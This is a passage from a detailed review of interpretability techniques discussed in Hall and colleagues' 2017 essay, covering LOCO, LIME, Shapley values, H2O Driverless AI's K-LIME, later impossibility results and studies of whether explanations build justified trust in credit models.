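These formulas measure different things. Suppose a model relies on savings and ignores total assets, a nearly identical variable. Blanking out savings changes the prediction a lot, but retraining without savings barely changes the error, because the new model uses total assets instead. A lender explaining one refusal needs to know what the existing model used, so the essay's version suits it better. That version also works before anyone knows whether the applicant would have defaulted.

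However, "Ideas on Interpreting Machine Learning" also credits its version of LOCO with the original's confidence intervals, which depend on retraining the model. In one test of the original method, only 5 of 500 inputs affected the outcome. A LASSO regression selected 17 inputs, including those 5. The LOCO intervals were well above zero for the 5 inputs that mattered and around zero for the other 12. An analyst who only blanks out values, without retraining the model, can't assume the same performance.

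Blanking out one input at a time can also miss important ones. A model might predict a 60 per cent risk of default if either of the last two payments was late, and 10 per cent if neither was. For an applicant who paid late both times, changing one payment to "on time" leaves the prediction at 60 per cent, so LOCO gives both payments an importance of zero. Ribeiro and colleagues saw this problem when they tested a method that removed words one by one, which did badly on decision trees. Hall and Gill warned in 2018 that LOCO can lose accuracy when inputs depend on one another in complex ways, and suggested Shapley values as a possible replacement.

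### Shapley values

The essay doesn't cover Shapley values, which became the main alternative soon afterwards. The idea was already available, since Goldstein and colleagues had cited a Shapley method from 2011. An input's Shapley value is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! × (P − |S| − 1)! / P! ] × [ g(S and j) − g(S) ]

Here P is the number of inputs, S runs over every set of inputs that excludes j, and g(S) is the model's prediction given only the inputs in S. The fraction gives equal weight to every order of adding the inputs.

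In the late-payment example, the reference is an applicant who paid on time twice. If the first late payment is counted first, it raises the risk from 10 to 60 per cent, and the second adds nothing. Reversing the order gives the second payment all 50 points, so each payment averages 25 points. The contributions always add up to the difference between the prediction and the reference value, and that value is normally the model's average prediction. Tree SHAP, a version for tree models, computes the contributions directly from the trees, without a surrogate.

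Treeinterpreter's contributions should add up in the same way, but Hall found that they didn't for some XGBoost models. Maximum activation analysis finds the records that produce the strongest output from particular neurons, or the smallest errors in particular trees. In the essay's example, a good customer and a fraudulent one activate different neurons. That would show that the network distinguishes between them, but not on what basis.

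Sensitivity analysis changes the inputs, or simulates events such as a recession, and checks whether the predictions still make sense. The essay calls it "perhaps the most important validation technique" for machine learning. Hall and Gill suggest trying inputs such as negative ages, values 10 to 20 per cent beyond any expected in new data, and random records. Unlike LIME, sensitivity analysis can test the model without a second model.

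### Hall's test with a known answer

In 2018 Hall tested these methods on simulated data for which he knew the true rule. The outcome was 1 when

x₁ × x₄ + |x₈| × x₉² ≥ 0.42

and 0 otherwise. He switched about 15 per cent of the outcomes at random and added eight inputs of pure noise. He then trained a gradient boosting machine and used LIME to explain three of its predictions, at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles.

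| Percentile | Model's prediction | LIME's prediction | LIME's intercept | R² of LIME's local model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| 50th | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 90th | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.40 |

The explanation at the 10th percentile was reasonable, since the four real inputs outweighed the noise. At the 50th, LIME's prediction was far from the model's. At the 90th, a noise input, x₂, ranked first, even though LIME's prediction was only 0.04 away from the model's. A close match on the case being explained therefore doesn't prove that the explanation is good, and the low R² was a better sign of the problem.

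Tree SHAP gave x₂ only a small contribution at the 90th percentile, which suggests that the error was in LIME's explanation. At the 50th percentile, both methods gave x₂ a fairly large contribution, and Hall concluded that the model was probably overemphasising noise there. Comparing the methods helped to show whether the explanation or the model was at fault.

The test covers only one model and three cases, and it uses Shapley values as the standard of accuracy. It also favors LIME, because Hall had used the Shapley results to pick the four real inputs and divide them into ranges so that the linear model could follow their curves.

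### Do the explanations match the model?

Later work has shown that the problem the essay briefly warns about in surrogates is much wider and also affects Shapley values. One cause is correlation between inputs. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete when the inputs are collinear, meaning they carry nearly the same information. For example, two good models trained on the same data may rely on different inputs, one on savings and the other on total assets. A ranking that stays the same for both models must be wrong about at least one of them, so a faithful ranking has to change from one model to the other. The only way to avoid this is to leave the two inputs tied, which makes the ranking incomplete.

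Explanations of a single model also disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of six methods on four benchmarks, in which the median rank correlation between methods was below 0.5. It argues that many such disagreements aren't errors, because the methods calculate different quantities and may, for example, compare the case with different baselines. *GRANITE* (2026) shows that when inputs depend on one another, methods can disagree even about an input with a simple linear effect. This complicates the essay's advice to mix and match. Agreement between LIME, LOCO and Shapley values is reassuring, but when they disagree, the analyst can't tell from the disagreement alone which one is wrong, or whether any of them is.

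Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more damaging result about Shapley values. If a model uses only savings, the Shapley value of savings is the applicant's predicted risk minus the model's average prediction. Two such models could both predict a risk of 0.30 for an applicant with $10,000 and both have an average prediction of 0.20, so both would give savings a value of +0.10. But saving another $1,000 could lower the predicted risk in one model and raise it in the other, so the applicant can't tell from the Shapley value whether saving more would help.

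The theorem extends this to any method whose contributions add up in the same way and that treats non-interacting inputs separately. If the type of model is flexible enough, as neural networks usually are, such a method cannot be guaranteed to beat random guessing about how the model behaves near a case. This is a worst-case result, but in experiments on neural networks trained on real data, Shapley values were also close to guessing at finding which direction of change would raise a prediction and which inputs the model was sensitive to. LIME and plain gradients could do better on simple tabular data. A monotonic model avoids part of the problem because the constraint fixes the direction of each effect in advance.

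Tests from 2026 gave mixed results on how faithful these methods are in practice. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compares LIME, Kernel SHAP (a model-agnostic way to estimate Shapley values) and feature ablation, which is nearly the same as the essay's LOCO, on 32 data sets. Its main score runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the inputs an explanation ranks highly actually change the prediction. On cases that every model got right, the average scores for groups of models with similar accuracy ranged from −0.08 to 0.28 for LIME, 0.28 to 0.57 for Kernel SHAP and 0.81 to 0.94 for ablation. Ablation did best partly because the score is also calculated by altering inputs. On a second measure of faithfulness, the three methods were about equal.

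LIME's explanations nevertheless changed far less than Kernel SHAP's when the inputs changed slightly. Some of that difference may be sampling noise, since each explanation used only 200 samples. A stable explanation can still describe the model poorly, so the essay's stability test isn't enough on its own. More accurate models didn't reliably get better explanations.

Results also depend heavily on the data. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) used a faithfulness score on which random explanations get about 0. Shapley values scored 0.63 and LIME 0.71 on Californian house prices, but 0.29 and 0.31 on wine quality. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) used simulated data and a different score. Both methods scored 0.79 on linear data, against 0.58 for random explanations. On smoothly nonlinear data, LIME scored 0.66 and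 Shapley values 0.62, against 0.56 for random explanations, and the margins of error overlapped. On data with abrupt steps, both did clearly better than random. The essay recommends LIME mainly for nonlinear functions, but LIME may be little better than chance on some of them.

The measures can be hard to interpret. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) found that removing the top 3 inputs from an XGBoost model shifted its predictions about as much as removing 82. The top 3 may account for nearly all of the shift, or the measure may be insensitive for that model. For a neural network, the inputs that LIME ranked highest clearly mattered most.

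### Hall's reply

In 2018, Hall recommended reporting R² or another measure of fit with every LIME explanation, inspecting the intercept, and using cross-validation to see how much the contributions vary. He thought a poor fit was often a sign of strong nonlinearity or interactions, but that explanations from a poorly fitting LIME model were probably unacceptable. In *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning*, Hall, Gill and Schmidt (2019) wrote that surrogates are usually "approximate, low-fidelity explainers" and recommended pairing them with methods that use the trained model directly, such as Tree SHAP, partial dependence and ICE. They also warned that people can manipulate LIME's explanations.

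Hall, Phan and Ambati used simulated data to show how a surrogate tree can be paired with partial dependence and ICE curves. The tree suggested that x₉ interacted with other inputs when x₉ was between about −1 and 1. The curves, drawn from the model itself, diverged from each other over the same range. The two methods work differently but pointed to the same interaction, which was part of the rule that generated the data.

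These checks would have caught LIME's mistake at the 90th percentile, and they are a clear improvement on the essay. They don't fully answer the later objections. R² can't show that a surrogate uses the same inputs as the model, and Shapley values can mislead even though they come from the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out and then querying the model many times. To find out whether more savings would have changed a refusal, a lender can raise the savings in that application step by step, rerunning the model each time. This applies the essay's sensitivity analysis to one person, and it answers the question exactly for every value the lender tries. The lender still has to keep the altered applications realistic, since someone who saves another $50,000 will usually have changed in other ways.

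## Reception, software, books and a changed view of trust

The essay drew little response outside H2O.ai. The fullest was *Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, a summary that the data science news site KDnuggets published in November 2017. Its writer called the essay "a great (if lengthy) read" and liked the third part best. The writer favoured automated machine learning, and thought that anyone who lets software build models will also need ways to understand them.

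The summary omits penalized regression and the classification of each technique, though the writer recognised that classification as the essay's focus. The writer concedes that surrogate models may not be accurate at all, asks why anyone would use them, and answers with the essay's passage about trust, which isn't about their accuracy.

Puri, Gupta and colleagues at Adobe cited the essay in *MAGIX* (2017), a research paper. They wanted to show marketers how personalization software makes its choices. They sort earlier methods by three of the essay's four criteria (complexity, scope and dependence on the model) and leave out the fourth, trust. They also write that techniques from the essay, such as partial dependence plots, are useful for monotonic functions. This is a misreading, because partial dependence plots can also show non-monotonic functions. These include their own example of a harder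 case, a loan model in which the risk of rejection falls between the ages of 20 and 25 and rises between 60 and 65.

Puri and colleagues have a better objection to surrogate trees. Every path through a tree starts with the same split, so every rule an analyst reads from the tree includes the input used in that split. They instead collect the conditions that LIME identifies as important in individual cases and combine them into separate if-then rules.

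Most other mentions come from Hall and his co-workers. But Dataiku, another seller of data science software, gave away copies of Hall and Gill's 2018 booklet, so at least one other company thought the material worth sharing with customers.

### From the essay to Driverless AI

H2O.ai put several of the essay's techniques into Driverless AI, a commercial product that builds models automatically. Six months after the essay, Hall, Gill and two colleagues, including Phan, described these techniques to users in the booklet *Machine Learning Interpretability with H2O Driverless AI* (2017). The booklet uses the essay's scheme to classify each technique, but the product's versions of several techniques differ from the essay's.

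| Technique | In the essay | In Driverless AI, September 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate tree | A small tree trained on the complex model's predictions | The same, with its error on display |
| LIME | A linear model weighted towards one case | K-LIME, with one linear model for each cluster of cases |
| LOCO | Blank out an input and run the model again | Remove the input's rules from a surrogate random forest |
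| Partial dependence | Average prediction as one input changes | The same, with a band for the spread of individual predictions |
| Monotonic models | Recommended for regulated work | Not yet available |

K-LIME works as follows:

1. Divide the training records into K clusters of similar customers.
2. In each cluster, fit a linear model to the complex model's predictions. Clusters with fewer than 20 members use a single linear model fitted to all the data.
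3. Choose the K that gives the highest R-squared.
4. For a given customer, multiply each coefficient in the cluster's model by the customer's value for that input. The largest products become the reason codes.

Ordinary LIME generates new samples around one case and fits a model to them, while K-LIME fits one model to the real records in each cluster, so everyone in a cluster shares the same coefficients. This gives similar customers comparable explanations and avoids the noise of random sampling, but the model fits customers at the edge of a cluster less well. Hall and colleagues also warn that very wide data or strongly correlated inputs can produce poor clusters.

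Their worked example is a credit-card customer whom the complex model gave a 0.740 probability of default. K-LIME's linear model gave 0.817, made up of

0.418 (intercept) + 0.251 + 0.056 + 0.041 + 0.037 + 0.019 + smaller terms

The five contributions after the intercept all come from late payments, and the largest comes from the most recent one. Hall and colleagues call the match between the two predictions acceptable and conclude that the reason codes are probably accurate. But the predictions differ by 0.077, which is more than any contribution except the first, so the example supports the top reason but not the order of the others. The booklet is also inconsistent about that order, since its equation puts the second payment status in second place and its ranked list of reasons puts it fourth.

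Hall and colleagues tell users to look for findings that recur across techniques, and they treat the agreement between K-LIME and LOCO as strong support. But in this product both are surrogates trained on the same predictions, so they can share the same mistakes. Only partial dependence and the individual curves are computed by querying the model itself. For the same customer, the individual curve stayed far above the average at every credit limit, which is better evidence that the limit didn't make the prediction so high.

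The product page *H2O Driverless AI* now lists K-LIME, Shapley values, surrogate trees, partial dependence, disparate impact analysis (which compares results across groups) and a reason code for every prediction. The software also writes documentation while a model trains, and an AI agent can plan and run the whole process. The product automates six stages, including interpretability, and H2O.ai describes each as a former bottleneck that is now "a checkbox".

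### Public notebooks and a commercial interest

Hall, Gill and Chan (2018), in *Practical Techniques for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, presented free code at FAT*, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. The tutorial recommended the essay as reading and had six notebooks:

- monotonic gradient boosting with XGBoost
- partial dependence and ICE plots
- decision tree surrogates
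- LOCO and reason codes
- LIME, with a check of the local model's R-squared
- sensitivity analysis

The notebooks were in some ways closer to the essay than the product was. They included monotonic models, which were only promised in the September 2017 booklet. They also had a separate exercise on sensitivity analysis, which Hall, Phan and Ambati rate highly in the essay and which the booklet covers mainly through ICE curves. The next additions Hall, Gill and Chan planned included Shapley values and treeinterpreter.

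Driverless AI produced nonlinear, non-monotonic models by default, the hardest class to interpret on the essay's scale. H2O.ai therefore needed customers in banking and insurance to accept explanations made after training. This commercial interest is a reason to be careful with the claim that explanations enhance trust, because the claim helped to sell the product and nobody at the company had published a test of it on users. It is a weak reason to doubt the techniques, since most came from academic researchers and anyone could run them without buying anything. Hall later argued against the claim while still at H2O.ai. The 2019 booklet by Hall and Gill opens with an advertisement in which Driverless AI's explanations, interpretable models and fairness tests are said to help data scientists "establish trust in their work". Some forty pages later, Hall and Gill write in a heading that explanations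 alone foster understanding, not trust.

### The booklets and the 2023 book

In the talk based on the essay, Hall said that readers found it very long and the team had almost considered turning it into a book. The two O'Reilly booklets came close to that, and both credit the essay for their classification, which they apply in a table for each technique. The 2018 booklet kept correlation graphs, two-dimensional projections, monotonic models and surrogates, but dropped glyphs from the section on seeing data. It added Shapley values, explainable neural networks, a short entry on fairness, and ways to test explanations, such as training a model on random data and checking that the explanations show nothing convincing.

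The 2019 edition added a section on limitations and much more on testing the model itself. It covers methods for reducing bias before, during and after training, and attacks in which someone alters an input slightly to change a decision. Its argument against relying on explanations for trust is inconsistent with its tables for LOCO and treeinterpreter, which still give agreement with expert knowledge as a ground for trust. The tables drop the essay's other ground, stability, which was in the 2018 versions and is easier to measure.

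In *Machine Learning for High-Risk Applications* (O'Reilly, 2023), a 466-page book on managing risk, Hall, Curtis and Pandey cover explanation alongside bias, privacy, security and the way organisations work. They keep the essay's advice to start simple. In the credit example in chapter 6, "Explainable Boosting Machines and Explaining XGBoost", they begin with penalized regression, then move to a generalized additive model and an explainable boosting machine, noting how much simplicity is lost at each step. They then try a monotonic XGBoost model.

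They dropped the idea that a technique can interpret a model by itself. They define an explanation as a detailed account of how a complex process works. An interpretation puts a result in context, using what a person already knows, and is "rarely achieved by technical approaches alone". By these definitions, a list of Shapley values can explain a refusal, but the applicant still has to work out what it means for them. Additive and monotonic models, which Hall called "interpretable" in 2019, also became "explainable models" in 2023.

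The second chapter, O'Reilly's *Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning*, ends with the British A-level scandal of 2020, when an algorithm helped set school-leavers' grades after the pandemic cancelled their exams. The chapter describes the model as explainable and well documented, yet its decisions were unaccountable. The case is a problem for both halves of the 2017 essay, because neither a readable model nor a good explanation lets a student get a wrong grade corrected.

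Two more recent publications under Hall's name differ because they reproduce texts of different ages. *高リスク分野のための機械学習* (Hall, Curtis and colleagues, 2025) is the Japanese edition of the 2023 book. In June 2026 H2O.ai reissued the Driverless AI booklet, in which Hall and colleagues still say that the techniques enhance trust by letting users compare a model with their expectations. The reissue still contains the 2017 statement that users "may soon" be able to train monotonic models, so it is better evidence of how little the company revised the text than of what Hall now believes.

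### From plausible explanations to tested models

In 2017 Hall and his co-authors held that an explanation adds to trust when it is stable and fits what experts know. The Driverless AI booklet contains the strongest version of this view: "Explanations should inspire trust and confidence in the Driverless AI model." Users who found an explanation unreasonable were to remove the problematic inputs or retrain with other settings. This can fix a real fault, but it can also lead an analyst to keep retraining until the explanation looks right, whether or not the model has improved.

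In guidelines presented at a December 2019 workshop on AI in finance, Hall and colleagues said that explanations should serve understanding, while trust should come from debugging and tests for discrimination. They conceded that explanations usually raise trust "as a side-effect" when people find them acceptable. The 2019 booklet lists three grounds for trust: accuracy, fairness and security. It includes security because tests of a model mean little if someone can later alter the model or its data unnoticed.

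Their main example is an unconstrained boosted-tree model of credit-card default. Shapley values showed that it relied most heavily on the latest repayment status. They then examined the residuals, which measure how far each prediction is from what happened. If the model gives a customer a 0.80 risk of default and the customer pays, the simple residual is 0 − 0.80 = −0.80. Large negative residuals were common among customers at least two months late, many of whom went on to pay, and large positive ones were common among customers who were up to date or nearly so, some of whom defaulted. The model relied heavily on repayment status and made poor predictions for customers who didn't fit the pattern. Hall and colleagues concluded that it was explainable but probably not trustworthy.

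The explanation passes the 2017 test. Any lender would expect a recent missed payment to matter most. The Driverless AI booklet used the same credit-card data, also found that the latest repayment status was the most important variable, and took the agreement between its techniques as a possible sign of stability. Two years later, Hall treated a similar pattern as a fault because he had also looked at the errors.

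The example doesn't fully prove that the model relied too much on repayment status, because any model that uses a strong but imperfect predictor will make large errors on the exceptions. Hall and colleagues needed a second model that relied on repayment status less and predicted better, and they don't report one.

Their fairness example is stronger. They compared the results for women and men from a monotonic model of the same data. Women received favourable decisions at 0.887 times the rate for men, which passes the four-fifths threshold commonly used in the United States. But among customers the model predicted would pay, women defaulted only 0.787 times as often as men. Men may therefore have been getting credit they couldn't repay, at the expense of women who could. American lenders generally can't use sex as an input, so it wouldn't appear in a ranking of inputs, and only comparing outcomes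 reveals the problem.

### Equally good models, different reasons

Breiman's idea that many good models exist, known as the multiplicity of good models, is another reason not to rely on a plausible explanation. Suppose two models predict default from a late payment and a low credit limit, each coded as 1 or 0:

model A = 0.10 + 0.30 × late payment + 0.10 × low limit

model B = 0.10 + 0.10 × late payment + 0.30 × low limit

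Models A and B both give 0.50 to a customer with a late payment and a low limit, and 0.10 to a customer with neither. If nearly all customers are in one of these two groups, the models will be about equally accurate. Yet the main reason for refusing the customer with both marks is the late payment in model A and the low limit in model B, and both explanations are exact, stable and easy to believe.

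Hall and Gill describe training as a search for the lowest point on a surface of errors. For a linear model, the surface is a bowl with one lowest point, so the weights and the explanations should hardly change after retraining. For a complex model, the surface has many valleys of similar depth. This picture understates the problem for linear models, including Models A and B, because when two inputs nearly always occur together, the bottom of the bowl is almost flat in one direction.

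Hall's advice on multiplicity changed along with his view of trust. The earlier advice was to look for recurring reasons. In 2019 Hall and Gill added that constrained models are probably the best way to keep explanations stable, and that an analyst can use multiplicity to choose an accurate model that is also fair and easy to explain. That is good advice if the analyst tests fairness separately. An analyst who chooses only by how reasonable the explanation looks will find a model that passes the 2017 test, because there are so many to choose from.

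### Do explanations help people notice errors?

Finding out whether explanations produce justified trust requires testing them on people, which Hall didn't do. In 2018 he and Gill called studies with human subjects impractical for most commercial teams. They also cited research suggesting that people may prefer simple explanations even when they are inaccurate.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's paper on LIME contains some of the best evidence for the 2017 view. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the model before seeing LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, and three did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible factor rose from 12 to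 25. The study had no control group, and the students may have grown more suspicious simply because the researchers asked them twice. The fault was also easy to recognise once the snow was highlighted.

The larger experiments in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) were less encouraging. In them, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Some saw how the model calculated its predictions, and others saw only the predictions. Those who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at working out what it would predict, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely. People who saw the workings were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information. The participants were not analysts, and they saw a simple model's formula instead of an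 explanation made after training. Even so, the result counts against the assumption that people who understand a model better will catch more of its errors.

The two studies are compatible if explanations work better as a warning than as reassurance. Snow is an absurd reason to call an animal a wolf, so the students lost trust they should never have had once they saw that the model relied on it. But a late payment is a sensible reason to predict default, so the same kind of explanation would not have alerted anyone to the fault in Hall's credit-card model.

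This is also the best defence of the 2017 essay, because accuracy tests can also miss flaws. The newsgroup classifier that relied on the word "Posting" scored well on held-out posts because they shared the quirk of the training data. A team that relied only on such a test would have approved the classifier, whereas LIME revealed its reliance on that word.
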